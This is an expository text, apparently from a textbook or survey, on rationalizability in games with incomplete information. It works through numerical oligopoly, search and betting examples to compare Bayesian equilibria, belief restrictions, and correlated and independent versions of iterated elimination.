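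If the restriction permits the beliefs held in an equilibrium, every pair (θᵢ, aᵢ) that occurs in that equilibrium survives elimination. A type's belief about rival types, combined with the rivals' strategies, yields a conjecture about their private information and actions. The restriction permits this conjecture, the type's own action is a best reply to it, and it gives probability only to pairs that occur in the equilibrium. Since each pair is justified by a conjecture over other players' pairs from the same equilibrium, no round eliminates any of them.

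For the other direction, we use the fact that each surviving pair (θᵢ, aᵢ) has a supporting conjecture that uses only surviving pairs. We create one type for each pair, which knows θᵢ and plays aᵢ. A conjecture about rival pairs is then also a belief about rival types, so we give each type the conjecture that supports its action. Every type then plays a best reply to the others' actual rules, so the rules form an equilibrium.

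For the matrix game without restrictions, this construction can produce the following types.

| Type | Rival type it is certain to face | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Row (A, Top) | Column (Left) | Top |
| Row (B, Top) | Column (Left) | Top |
| Row (B, Bottom) | Column (Right) | Bottom |
| Column (Left) | Row (B, Top) | Left |
| Column (Right) | Row (A, Top) | Right |

Every action in the table is a best reply, but if Row (B, Top) meets Column (Right), both earn 0. Each is mistaken about the other's type, though not about the other's rule. Requiring Column to consider A more likely than B rules out the type Column (Left), which is certain of B.

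The theorem would fail if the types had to share a common prior. Even when all payoffs are known, some games have rationalizable actions that players never choose in any equilibrium with a common prior. The construction may also create two types that act differently despite having the same private information and the same belief hierarchy about the parameters. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that such pairs are usually avoidable. Without belief restrictions, the types can all have different first-order beliefs in almost all simultaneous-move games where each player has at least two possible values of private information.

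### What the standard model leaves out

Battigalli compares the standard Bayesian model with the full set of equilibria in an example where two firms choose outputs. To put numbers on his example, let the price be 16 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the firms' outputs. Firm 1's cost is 4 per unit, which everyone knows. Firm 2's cost per unit, c, is between 1 and 7, and only firm 2 knows it. Firm 1's best reply is (12 − q₂)/2 and firm 2's is (16 − c − q₁)/2, where each firm uses the output it expects from the other.

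Elimination leaves firm 1 with outputs from 3 to 5 and firm 2, when its cost is c, with outputs from (11 − c)/2 to (13 − c)/2. Each firm's range consists of its best replies to the other's. Across all its possible costs, firm 2 may produce anything from 2 to 6, and firm 1's best replies to those outputs run from 5 down to 3.

In the standard model, firm 1 has a single commonly known belief about c. If the average cost under that belief is m, firm 1 produces (8 + m)/3 in equilibrium. As m goes from 1 to 7, firm 1's output goes from 3 to 5, the same range as under elimination. Firm 2's range at each cost is also the same. But the standard model allows fewer combinations of outputs, because firm 2 can work out firm 1's output exactly and responds to it. For example, a firm 2 with a cost of 1 produces 5 if firm 1 produces 5, and produces 6 only if firm 1 produces 3.

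With richer types, both firms can be wrong at once. Suppose each firm may be of type X or type Y, and each is certain that the other's type matches its own. Firm 1 of type X is also certain that c is 7 and produces 5, while firm 1 of type Y is certain that c is 1 and produces 3. If firm 1 is of type X and firm 2 is of type Y with a cost of 1, they produce 5 and 6, because firm 1 wrongly expects firm 2 to have a cost of 7 and firm 2 wrongly expects firm 1 to produce 3.

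At that cost, the standard model gives prices between 6 and 7 across all possible values of m, but the equilibria across all type descriptions give prices between 5 and 8. Battigalli plots one firm's output on each axis and shows that the output pairs that survive elimination fill a rectangle, while the standard equilibria cover only a parallelogram inside it.

An action that elimination removes cannot occur in any equilibrium consistent with the restrictions, no matter how the analyst describes the types. If several actions survive and a particular Bayesian model predicts only one, the extra precision comes from that model's assumptions about beliefs. Experience may not justify those assumptions. Battigalli argues that if the same players meet repeatedly and the parameter never changes, they can at most learn to play a Nash equilibrium of the game with its true payoffs. They would have no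 reason to converge on a Bayesian equilibrium, in which actions depend on beliefs about payoffs the game does not have.

Economists who design rules for allocating goods use the theorem to avoid checking every type description. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (2026) requires an efficient allocation after every combination of messages that survives elimination. Each agent may hold any belief consistent with what he observes. If no agents are connected, the procedure reduces to elimination with unrestricted beliefs.

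### Elimination without beliefs or types

In *Incomplete Information and Iterated Strict Dominance*, Bach and Perea reach the unrestricted result by a procedure that does not involve beliefs. In this procedure, *generalized iterated strict dominance*, each player has a list of possible payoff functions, which depend only on the players' actions. Each function has a separate *decision problem*, a table with the player's remaining actions as rows and her rivals' remaining actions as columns.

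In each round, the analyst first removes a rival's action from the columns if it no longer appears in that rival's decision problem for any of his possible payoff functions. The analyst then removes every row that is strictly dominated by another row or a random mixture of rows. Columns need not record a rival's payoff function, because it doesn't affect the player's payoff once the rival's action is given.

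In Bach and Perea's example, Alice and Bob each choose a color to wear to a party. Each gets 3 for wearing their favorite color, 2 for their second favorite and 1 for their third, but both get 0 if they wear the same color. Alice prefers blue to red to yellow. She knows that Bob prefers either red to yellow to blue, or yellow to blue to red, but she doesn't know which.

| Round | Alice | Bob, if he likes red best | Bob, if he likes yellow best |
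|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | drops yellow | drops blue | drops red |
| **2** | no change | no change | drops blue |
| **3** | drops red | no change | no change |
| **4** | no change | drops yellow | no change |
| **Left** | blue | red | yellow |

Ruling out yellow for Alice in round one requires a mixture. If she chooses blue with probability 0.4 and red with probability 0.6, she gets at least 1.2 on average whatever Bob wears, while yellow never gives her more than 1. In round two, a Bob who likes yellow best knows that Alice will not wear it, so yellow is sure to give him 3. Bob's two decision problems no longer include blue, so Alice can for the first time be sure of being the only one in blue, and she drops red in round three. A Bob who likes red best can then wear it safely.

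Bach and Perea prove that an action survives for a payoff function exactly when it is a rational choice for that function under common belief in rationality. The surviving pairs of actions and payoff functions are therefore the same as under Δ-rationalizability without restrictions. The procedure suits an analyst who knows the possible payoffs and nothing about beliefs, but it cannot include a restriction such as "Bob probably likes red best", because the columns do not link Bob's actions to his tastes.

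Bach and Perea also relate their result to interim correlated rationalizability, which fixes each type's whole belief hierarchy about the payoffs before elimination begins. Running that procedure for every possible hierarchy and combining the surviving actions gives the same set as generalized iterated strict dominance.

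## How fast price and quantity ranges shrink, and what width remains

Alice and Bob chose among three colors, so each round of elimination either removed or kept each color. A firm that sets a price chooses from a continuous range, and each round can trim both ends of that range. We can then ask how much each round removes and how wide the range is after infinitely many rounds.

Joep van Sloun's *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information* shows how fast the ranges shrink and how wide they remain in two small models, one where firms choose prices and one where they choose quantities. Each firm may hold any belief from a given set about its rival's payoff parameter, and both firms know this set.

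### Two firms that choose prices

Two firms sell similar products at prices p₁ and p₂. Firm 1 sells a − p₁ + p₂ units, so it loses one sale for each euro it adds to its own price and gains one for each euro its rival adds. Only firm 1 knows its cost per unit, θ₁. Its profit is

(p₁ − θ₁)(a − p₁ + p₂),

and firm 2's profit has the same form. Since profit changes in proportion to p₂, firm 1 needs to know only the average price E that it expects from its rival.

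If firm 1 raises its price slightly, it earns more on each of the a − p₁ + E units it expects to sell, but it loses some sales, each worth the margin p₁ − θ₁. The gain and the loss balance when a − p₁ + E equals p₁ − θ₁, so the best reply is

p₁ = (a + θ₁ + E)/2.

Suppose a is 10, each firm's cost is between 0 and 8, and firms can charge any price from 0 to 40. A firm whose cost is 4 then has a best reply of 7 + E/2.

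A firm treats all costs for its rival from 0 to 4 as equally likely, and does the same for costs from 4 to 8. It may divide the probability between these two halves of the range in any way. The rival's expected cost can therefore be anything from 2, if the firm is certain of the lower half, to 6, if it is certain of the upper half.

In round one, the rival may charge any price from 0 to 40. Our firm's best reply rises from 7 if the rival charges 0 to 27 if the rival charges 40, so this round eliminates prices below 7 and above 27. Beliefs about costs don't matter yet, because a rival with any cost might still charge any price.

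Beliefs about the rival's cost do make a difference in round two. By the same calculation, a rival with cost θ₂ now charges between 5 + θ₂/2 and 25 + θ₂/2. The highest average price our firm can expect is 25 + 6/2 = 28, if it thinks the rival's cost is in the upper half and the rival will charge the top of this range. Its best reply is then 21. The lowest average price it can expect is 5 + 2/2 = 6, and its best reply is then 10. Later rounds repeat this calculation with the new ranges.

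| After round | Lowest price | Highest price | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **1** | 7 | 27 | 20 |
| **2** | 10 | 21 | 11 |
| **3** | 11.5 | 18 | 6.5 |
| **4** | 12.25 | 16.5 | 4.25 |
| **5** | 12.625 | 15.75 | 3.125 |
| **Limit** | 13 | 15 | 2 |

A firm with a different cost has the same ranges from round one onward, shifted by half the cost difference. The sales formula can give a negative number when one firm charges far more than the other, but not for any pair of prices that survives round four.

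Two conjectures per round are enough because the best reply rises with E. The permitted conjecture with the highest E combines the highest belief about costs with the highest surviving price at every cost. This holds only because the highest surviving price rises with cost. If high-cost firms charged less than low-cost firms, a firm that expected high costs would expect lower prices. Conjectures between the two extremes give every value of E in between, so the range has no gaps.

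For any level of demand a, any highest cost φ and any highest price P, the range for a firm with cost θ after round k runs from

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)a + (1 − 2/2ᵏ)φ/8 + θ/2

to

(1 − 1/2ᵏ)a + (1 − 2/2ᵏ)3φ/8 + P/2ᵏ + θ/2.

In the limit, the range runs from a + φ/8 + θ/2 to a + 3φ/8 + θ/2. It does not depend on the highest price P. If P were raised from 40 to 80 in the example, the firms would need about one extra round of reasoning to reach the same precision.

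### The part of the width that stays

From round one onward, each width in the table is half the previous one plus 1. After round k it equals

2 + 36/2ᵏ.

The second term reflects a firm's uncertainty about which price a rival with a given cost will charge. Each round of elimination halves the term, because a firm's best reply moves by only half as much as the price it expects its rival to charge. After eight rounds, the term has fallen to 0.14.

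The first term reflects ignorance of beliefs, which no amount of reasoning about rationality removes. One firm may expect an average rival cost of 2 and another may expect 6. This difference of 4 changes the rival's price by 2, which changes the firm's best reply by 1. Each round halves the existing width and adds another 1, so the total approaches 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. In general, the remaining width is one quarter of the cost range. In the sum, the 1 comes from the firm's own belief about costs and the 1/2 from what it thinks its rival believes, and each further level of belief about beliefs counts half as much as the one before.

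The quarter depends on the set of beliefs. In Van Sloun's example, a firm cannot be certain that its rival's cost is 0, or that it is 8, although Van Sloun describes the example as one of complete uncertainty about that cost. We can find the final range for other sets by supposing that both firms commonly expect an average cost of m. If a rival with cost θ₂ charges x + θ₂/2, a firm with cost θ expects an average price of x + m/2 and replies with 5 + θ/2 + x/2 + m/4. Both firms follow the same rule if this equals x + θ/2, so x = 10 + m/2. A firm with cost 4 then charges 12 + m/2, and the lowest and highest permitted values of m give the two ends of its range.

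| Permitted beliefs about the rival's cost | Average cost expected | Final price at own cost 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Any belief | 0 to 8 | 12 to 16 |
| Uniform within each half, any weights | 2 to 6 | 13 to 15 |
| The same, with the upper half at least as likely | 4 to 6 | 14 to 15 |
| Uniform over the whole range | 4 | 14 |

Allowing every belief doubles the width of the remaining price range, from a quarter of the cost range to half of it. With a single commonly known belief, the price range shrinks to one price, the firm's price in the only Bayesian equilibrium.

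As in Battigalli's two-firm market, each end of a range is also the Bayesian equilibrium price for some commonly known belief, but firms with different beliefs can misjudge each other.

Such a mistake can cost little. Suppose both firms have a cost of 4, and one charges 15 while the other charges 13. The first firm sells 8 units and earns 88. Its best reply to 13, a price of 13.5, would have earned 90.25.

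### Two firms that choose quantities

The prices in this market are *strategic complements*, meaning that a higher price from one firm raises the other's best reply. When firms choose quantities, their actions are usually *strategic substitutes*, so a firm that expects more output from its rival produces less.

In van Sloun's quantity model, both firms know that they have the same cost c per unit, but they are unsure how fast the price falls as output rises. Firm 1's profit is

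(a − θ₁(q₁ + q₂) − c)q₁,

where q₁ and q₂ are the outputs and θ₁ is firm 1's own estimate of the slope of demand. Firm 2 uses its own estimate θ₂, which firm 1 does not know. Firm 1's best reply to an expected rival output of E is

q₁ = (a − c)/(2θ₁) − E/2.

Suppose that a − c is 24, that the slopes are between 1 and 2, and that neither firm can produce more than 12. A firm whose own estimate is 1.5 then has the best reply 8 − E/2. As before, the firm may split probability in any way between the lower and upper halves of the range of slopes, but it treats all slopes within each half as equally likely.

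In round one, the rival may produce anything from 0 to 12, so our firm produces between 2, its best reply to 12, and 8, its best reply to 0. In every later round, the rival's highest remaining output likewise determines our firm's lowest, and the rival's lowest determines our firm's highest.

After round one, a rival with slope θ₂ produces between 12/θ₂ − 6 and 12/θ₂. A steeper slope means less output, so our firm expects the least output when it is certain that θ₂ is in the upper half and that the rival produces the minimum for its slope. The average of 12/θ₂ is then about 6.90, so the rival's expected output is 0.90 and our firm's best reply is 7.55. Our firm expects the most output when it is certain that θ₂ is in the lower half and that the rival produces the maximum for its slope. The rival's expected output is then the average of 12/θ₂, about 9.73, and our firm's best reply is 3.13.

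| After round | Lowest output | Highest output |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 12 |
| **1** | 2 | 8 |
| **2** | 3.13 | 7.55 |
| **3** | 3.36 | 6.98 |
| **4** | 3.64 | 6.87 |
| **Limit** | 3.81 | 6.64 |

The gap between the current width and the final width again halves in every round, but the individual bounds move unevenly. The lower bound rises by 1.13 in round two and by only 0.23 in round three, because each rise depends on how far the rival's upper bound fell in the previous round.

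The belief set matters even more here than in the price model. If a firm could be certain that its rival had any particular slope from 1 to 2, elimination would stop after round one. A rival with slope 1 might still produce 12 and one with slope 2 might still produce nothing, so our firm could justify every output from 2 to 8. With a commonly known uniform belief over all slopes in that range, it would have to produce about 5.23.

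We chose a capacity of 12 so that no bound falls below zero. Van Sloun's general formulas allow negative bounds. With a capacity of 24, they would give our firm a lowest output of −4 after round one, so an analyst would have to replace it with zero and recalculate the later rounds.

### A theorem about lowest and highest choices

The price calculation is a special case of a theorem in van Sloun's paper. In the theorem, each player knows a parameter from one interval of numbers and chooses an action from another. The theorem needs four assumptions.

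- *Increasing differences.* Moving to a higher action becomes more attractive, or at least no less so, when the player's own parameter rises or when she considers high actions by her rivals more likely.
- *A single best reply.* Every permitted conjecture has exactly one.
- *Continuity.* If one conjecture supports a low action and another supports a high one, some blend of the two supports each action in between.
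- *Extreme beliefs.* The set of permitted beliefs about rivals' parameters contains a highest and a lowest belief.

One belief counts as higher than another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as much probability to parameters above that threshold. Statisticians call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. Some pairs of beliefs can't be ranked this way. For example, a player who is certain that a rival's cost is 4 gives more probability to costs above 3 than a player who thinks 0 and 8 are equally likely, but less to costs above 5.

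Under these assumptions, the actions that survive each round form an interval. Its upper end is the best reply to the highest belief about parameters when every rival type plays its highest surviving action, and its lower end is the best reply to the lowest belief when every rival type plays its lowest surviving action. Both ends weakly increase in the player's own parameter, so the same argument applies in the next round, where a player who expects higher parameters also expects higher actions.

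New information therefore changes the prediction only if it changes the highest or lowest permitted belief. For example, if an industry survey rules out some moderate beliefs about costs but neither extreme, the predicted range of prices stays the same.

The assumptions are sufficient but not always necessary. In the price model, the best reply depends on beliefs about costs only through their average, and the two unranked beliefs have the same average, 4. If firms could hold only these two beliefs, elimination would still leave the single price of 14.

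It is difficult to check directly that expected payoffs have increasing differences, so van Sloun gives conditions on the payoff function instead. With two players, it is enough that raising the rival's action or a player's own parameter never reduces that player's gain from a slightly higher action. With more players, the effect of one rival's action on that gain must also not depend on what the other rivals do. Many models of competition between firms meet this requirement. Van Sloun warns that it may exclude games about public goods, in which one person's contribution can matter less when others have already given enough.

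### When the range shrinks to one action

In both examples, a player's best reply moves by half as much as the rival action she expects. More generally, suppose it moves by at most s units for each unit change in that expected action. If the current range has width w, and differences in beliefs about the parameters can by themselves shift the best reply by up to b, the next range is no wider than sw + b. When s is below 1, repeated elimination brings the width to a limit of at most b/(1 − s). In the price model, s is 1/2 and b is 1, which gives the final width of 2. With one commonly known belief about the parameters, b is zero and only one action survives.

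As s approaches 1, elimination becomes slower and ignorance of beliefs matters more. If s is 0.9 and b is 1, the final width can be as much as 10, and each round removes only a tenth of the excess above 10. If s is 1 or more, the argument gives no limit on the final width.

With several rivals, s must measure the response to all of them changing their actions together. Bergemann and Morris's condition, |γ|(n − 1) < 1, works the same way, since each of the n − 1 rivals contributes |γ|. The number of firms therefore matters when they choose quantities.

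Suppose the price is 16 minus total output and every firm is commonly known to have a cost of 4. A firm's best reply is (12 − E)/2, where E is now the total output it expects from all the others. With two firms, each firm's output range is 0 to 6 after round one, 3 to 6 after round two and 3 to 4.5 after round three, shrinking toward the equilibrium output of 4. With three firms, round one again leaves 0 to 6. But the other two firms together may produce anything from 0 to 12, so the best replies again run from 0 to 6. Elimination stops there, even though the only equilibrium has each firm produce 3.

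Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, give a sufficient condition for a unique equilibrium: each firm's profit depends only on its own output and total output, and its best reply falls by less than one unit for each extra unit its rivals produce combined. The three-firm market satisfies this condition because the best reply falls by half a unit. But when each of the two rivals raises output by one unit, their combined output rises by two, so the best reply falls by a whole unit, which is enough to stop the range from shrinking.

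Among the surviving outputs, 0 and 6 form a two-step cycle. A firm that expects the others to produce nothing produces 6, and a firm that expects the others to produce 6 each produces nothing. Guesnerie and Jara-Moroni (2007), in *Expectational coordination in a class of economic models*, use such cycles to find the surviving set in markets with very many small producers whose actions are substitutes. In one of their examples, farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. They grow little if they expect a large harvest and hence a low price, and a lot if they expect a small harvest.

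Differences between firms also affect how many outcomes survive elimination. *Rationalizability and Efficiency in an Asymmetric Cournot Oligopoly* studies firms that choose quantities under linear demand, and finds that multiple rationalizable outcomes are more likely when the firms are similar. A merger makes the firms less alike, and so makes behavior outside the equilibrium less likely. In airline data, moving 1% of market share from a small carrier to a larger one reduced the volatility of each carrier's passenger numbers by 1.3%.

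### Extreme equilibria as bounds

Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that in games with strategic complements, the highest actions that survive elimination form an equilibrium, and so do the lowest. If the game has only one equilibrium, the range therefore shrinks to one action.

If everyone expects all the others to take their highest possible actions, the best replies are the upper limits for round one, since no other expectation could justify a higher action. If everyone then expects the others to choose these limits, the best replies are the upper limits for round two, which are no higher than the first. The limits keep falling or stay where they are until they settle at actions that are best replies to one another, which form an equilibrium. Starting from the lowest actions leads to an equilibrium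 in the same way, and the two equilibria may coincide.

This result requires payoffs to be continuous in the rivals' actions, so that the limits of the sequence are still best replies. If a player chooses several things at once, such as the prices of several products, it also requires complementarity among those choices.

Milgrom and Roberts apply the theorem to firms that set prices for competing products. For several standard forms of demand, including linear demand, they show that there is only one equilibrium and hence only one rationalizable price for each firm. The result requires that a firm's incentive to raise its price depend more on its own price than on all its rivals' prices combined. If there were two equilibria, some firm's price would differ between them by at least as much as any rival's. The differences in its rivals' prices would then be too small to justify the difference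 in its own.

The bounds also apply to players who learn from experience. Milgrom and Roberts consider players who meet repeatedly and eventually choose only actions that their rivals' recent behavior could justify, or actions between these. With complements, play ends up between the lowest and the highest equilibrium, wherever it started. Players need not work through any rounds of reasoning or even know their rivals' payoffs.

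The theorem also applies to quantity competition between two firms. Vives (1990) reverses the order of one firm's outputs, so that a "higher" action for that firm means producing less. Each firm then responds to a higher action by the other with a higher action of its own. This doesn't work with three firms, because every pair of firms would need opposite orders, which is impossible. Three firms can therefore have a single equilibrium and still have a wide range of rationalizable outputs.

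### Elimination that stalls between two equilibria

Milgrom and Roberts note that the two extreme equilibria can be so far apart that elimination removes nothing. In one of their examples, traders in a market search for partners, and each trader gains more from her own effort when others put in more effort. Nobody gains by searching alone, so whenever effort is costly, there is an equilibrium in which no one searches.

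To add private information, suppose there are two traders, and each knows her own search cost but not the other's. A trader who chooses effort x and expects an average effort of E from the other has the expected payoff

xE − θx³/3,

where θ is 1 if her cost is low and 4 if it is high. Her best reply is the square root of E/θ. Suppose it is common knowledge that each trader considers the other's two possible costs equally likely, and that effort is between 0 and 1.

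| After round | Low-cost trader | High-cost trader |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.50 |
| **2** | 0 to 0.87 | 0 to 0.43 |
| **3** | 0 to 0.81 | 0 to 0.40 |
| **4** | 0 to 0.78 | 0 to 0.39 |
| **Limit** | 0 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.375 |

The upper limits approach a Bayesian equilibrium in which a low-cost trader chooses an effort of 0.75 and a high-cost trader 0.375. Average effort is then 0.5625. The low-cost trader's best reply is the square root of this, 0.75, and the high-cost trader's is half of that, 0.375. The lower limits stay at zero, because a trader who expects no effort from the other makes none herself.

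Every effort between the two equilibria also survives. For example, a low-cost trader may choose 0.5 because she expects an average effort of 0.25, even though she does not choose 0.5 in either of the model's two Bayesian equilibria.

In van Sloun's two examples, a single commonly known belief about the parameters leaves a single choice. The search game shows that this does not hold for complements in general. The traders know each other's beliefs about costs exactly but still don't know which of the two equilibria the other expects. Near the upper equilibrium, the average best reply moves by only about half as much as expected effort, so the upper limits keep closing in on that equilibrium. Near zero, the average best reply moves by far more than expected effort, so a slightly more optimistic trader would search much harder.

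Both traders would be better off in the upper equilibrium, but rationality and common belief in rationality do not guarantee that they reach it. At an average effort of 0.5625, a low-cost trader expects a payoff of about 0.28 and a high-cost trader about 0.14, while both get zero if no one searches. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the highest equilibrium is best for everyone whenever each player benefits from higher actions by the others.

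### Bounds for every type

In the search game, each of the two cost types held one commonly known belief. Types may also differ in what they believe about other types, and the bounds extend to that case. Vives and Vravosinos explain that if a game has strategic complements for every value of the payoff parameters, the game with private information does too. One rule for assigning actions to types is higher than another if it never assigns any type a lower action. The highest and lowest Bayesian equilibria then bound the rationalizable rules.

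In *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Vives and Van Zandt show that, under two further assumptions, higher types never take lower actions in the greatest and least Bayesian equilibria. The first is that a player has a stronger incentive to raise her action when types are higher. The second is that a player with a higher type considers high types among the others at least as likely as a player with a lower type does. In the price model, a high-cost firm must expect its rival's cost to be at least as high as a low-cost firm expects. The players need not share a prior. Van Zandt (2010), in *Interim Bayesian Nash equilibrium on universal type spaces for supermodular games*, proves that greatest and least equilibria exist when beliefs are part of each type and every type must choose a best reply.

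Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, extend the bounds to markets with so many players that no individual affects the overall outcome, without needing to rank the types. Their model has only one Bayesian equilibrium exactly when each player has only one rationalizable action for each belief she might hold. So if an analyst finds two different equilibria, elimination will not give a single answer, and if the greatest and least equilibria coincide, she can skip the rounds of elimination.

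If the two extreme equilibria do not coincide, the distance between them measures the uncertainty that remains. *Beliefs and rationalizability in games with complementarities* (Mathevet 2012) gives an upper limit on this distance that an analyst can calculate without running any rounds of elimination. The limit applies when each player has finitely many actions and her highest and lowest actions are strictly dominant in some extreme states. It depends on how strong the complementarities are and on how a player's beliefs change with her type. If her type rises, she may expect a better state, and she may also expect the others' types to rise by more or less than her own. When both effects are strong enough relative to the complementarities, the two extreme equilibria must coincide.

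## Timing and correlation: four versions of the procedure

In games with strategic complements, the strategies that survive elimination lie between the least and greatest Bayesian equilibria. In other games, the surviving set can depend on two modelling choices, even when the payoffs, the types and every type's beliefs are fixed. The first is whether players plan before they learn their types or decide afterwards. The second is whether a player can believe that a rival's action varies with a payoff parameter the rival does not know. Together, these choices give four versions of the procedure.

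### Planning before or after learning one's type

Game theorists call the stage before players learn their types *ex ante* and the stage after they learn them *interim*. The textbook by Battigalli and colleagues compares the two stages in a game with two equally likely states, A and B. Only Row knows the state, and only Column's payoff depends on it.

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
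|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Middle** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 |

Right always earns Column 2. Left earns him 3 if Row chooses Top in state A or Bottom in state B, and nothing otherwise.

If elimination proceeds type by type, Row may have one conjecture when she knows that the state is A and another when she knows that it is B. Let q be the probability she gives to Left. Top then earns her 3q, Middle 2 and Bottom 3(1 − q). Top is a best reply when q is at least 2/3, Bottom when q is at most 1/3, and Middle in between, so each type of Row keeps all three actions. Elimination removes neither of Column's actions either. Right is a best reply if Row chooses Middle, and Left earns him 3 for certain if she chooses Top in A and Bottom in B.

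Now suppose Row chooses a complete plan, such as "Top in A, Middle in B", before she learns the state. She has nine plans and a single conjecture about Column. Round one removes the two plans that use Top in one state and Bottom in the other, because Top is a best reply only when q is at least 2/3 and Bottom only when q is at most 1/3. Plans that combine Top and Middle survive because both actions are best replies when q is 2/3, and plans that combine Middle and Bottom survive because both are best replies when q is 1/3.

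Under each of the seven remaining plans, Column gets 3 from Left in at most one of the two states. His average payoff from Left is at most 1.5, which is less than the 2 he gets from Right, so round two removes Left. Row's best reply to Right is Bottom in both states, so round three leaves one action for each player.

The two procedures differ because type-by-type elimination lets Row's two types hold different conjectures about Column. Row may be confident that Column will play Left if she learns that the state is A, and confident that Column will play Right if she learns that it is B, even though Column cannot tell the states apart. If Row plans in advance, she has one conjecture for both states.

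A plan's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs to each type, weighted by the types' prior probabilities. If all these probabilities are positive, a plan is a best reply to a conjecture exactly when each type's action is a best reply to that same conjecture. Every action in a surviving plan therefore also survives elimination type by type. But a plan made up of actions that survive type by type may itself be eliminated, because different types' actions may be best replies only to different conjectures.

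Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris (2007), in *Interim correlated rationalizability*, point out an exception for types with zero prior probability. A player who plans in advance loses nothing by choosing a bad action for a type she considers impossible. If her rival considers that type possible, he may expect the bad action, which can justify actions that type-by-type elimination would remove.

Timing makes no such difference to Bayesian equilibrium. In equilibrium, both of Row's types know Column's rule, so they cannot hold different conjectures about it. The only equilibrium has Row playing Bottom in both states and Column playing Right.

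Battigalli and colleagues find the gap between the versions disturbing. Maximizing expected payoff before learning one's type is equivalent to maximizing it afterward, so rationality and common belief in rationality should give one prediction, whether or not players really had a chance to plan before learning their types. If the versions give different predictions, at least one must rest on a further assumption.

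### What a player may believe about her rivals' actions

Dekel and colleagues compare two interim procedures, *interim correlated rationalizability* (ICR) and *interim independent rationalizability* (IIR). Let p(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) be the probability that type tᵢ assigns to the rivals' types t₋ᵢ and the payoff parameter θ. If a player knows her own cost, her type assigns probability 1 to that cost.

Both procedures begin with every action for every type. In each round, type tᵢ keeps action aᵢ if some conjecture ν over the rivals' types, the parameter and the rivals' actions meets three conditions.

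1. ν gives positive probability only to rivals' actions that still remain for their types.
2. aᵢ maximizes the sum of ν(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) · uᵢ(θ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over everything the type does not know.
3. ν combines the type's given beliefs with a rule σ for how the rivals act.

The procedures differ only in the third condition:

ICR: ν(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) = p(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · σ(a₋ᵢ | t₋ᵢ, θ)

IIR: ν(t₋ᵢ, θ, a₋ᵢ) = p(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · ∏ⱼ σⱼ(aⱼ | tⱼ)

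Under ICR, the probabilities of the rivals' actions may depend on all their types together and on θ, while under IIR each rival's action may depend only on his own type. ICR permits every conjecture that IIR permits, so it never removes an action that IIR keeps.

*Interactive Epistemology and Solution Concepts for Games with Asymmetric Information* (Battigalli, Di Tillio and colleagues, 2011) shows that IIR with two players and finitely many types is ordinary rationalizability in a larger game where each type is a separate player. This is the type-by-type elimination from the example above, where neither it nor ICR removes anything.

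### A bet that survives only with correlation

The two procedures give different answers in a betting game from Dekel and colleagues. Two players each decide whether to bet, and betting costs 1. If both bet, the loser also pays the winner 3. Player 1 wins in state A and player 2 wins in state B. Both players consider the states equally likely, neither has any private information, and all this is common belief. Each player therefore has a single type.

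| | A: Bet | A: Decline | B: Bet | B: Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bet** | 2, −4 | −1, 0 | −4, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Decline** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Under IIR, player 1 must expect her rival to bet with the same probability r in both states. Her expected payoff from betting is then

r · (½ · 2 + ½ · (−4)) + (1 − r) · (−1) = −1,

whatever r is. Declining earns 0, so round one removes betting for her, and by the same calculation for him.

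Under ICR, player 1 may expect player 2 to bet in state A and decline in state B. Betting then earns her ½ · 2 + ½ · (−1) = ½. Player 2 may expect player 1 to decline in state A and bet in state B, so betting survives for both. Declining also survives because it is the best reply to a rival who never bets, so ICR eliminates no actions in any round.

So each player can bet because she expects the other to bet exactly when betting is bad for him. When beliefs about the parameters are unrestricted, players may agree to a trade because each is confident that the state favors her. In this game, both players are known to consider the states equally likely, so they can disagree only about behavior.

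*No-trade theorems* rule out purely speculative trade between rational players who share a prior. Dekel and colleagues explain that their example does not contradict these theorems. The players share a prior about the state, but they disagree about how likely a trade is in each state, and each thinks she is outguessing the other.

Correlation cannot justify every bet. If a player who bet alone lost 4 instead of 1, even the most favorable conjecture would give her an expected payoff of ½ · 2 + ½ · (−4) = −1, so ICR would also remove betting. Two players could still bet if each were certain that the state favored her.

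### Types with identical beliefs

A second game from Dekel and colleagues shows that IIR can depend on details of the types that are unrelated to beliefs about payoffs. Row can choose Down for a certain payoff of 3/5 or Up for a risky one. Column gets 0 whatever happens, so every action is optimal for him. The table lists only Row's payoffs.

| | A: Left | A: Right | B: Left | B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
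| **Up** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Down** | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

Again, it is common belief that both players consider the states equally likely. If each player has one type, IIR requires Row to expect Left with the same probability in both states. Up then earns her 1/2 on average, so IIR removes it. ICR keeps Up because Row may expect Left in state A and Right in state B.

Now give each player two types, X and Y. Row's type X has these beliefs:

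| | Column is type X | Column is type Y |
|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **State B** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

For Row's type Y, the two columns are swapped, and Column's types hold the corresponding beliefs about Row. Every type still assigns probability 1/2 to state A, and this is common belief. So all the types, including those in the one-type version, have the same belief hierarchy. Game theorists call such types *redundant*.

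They are not redundant under IIR. Row's type X may now expect Left from Column's type X and Right from Column's type Y. Up then gives Row a payoff of 1 if the state is A and Column is type X, or if the state is B and Column is type Y. Together these cases have probability 2/3, which is more than 3/5, so Up survives. Up also survives for Row's type Y, who may hold the opposite conjecture. Under ICR, Up survives in both versions of the game.

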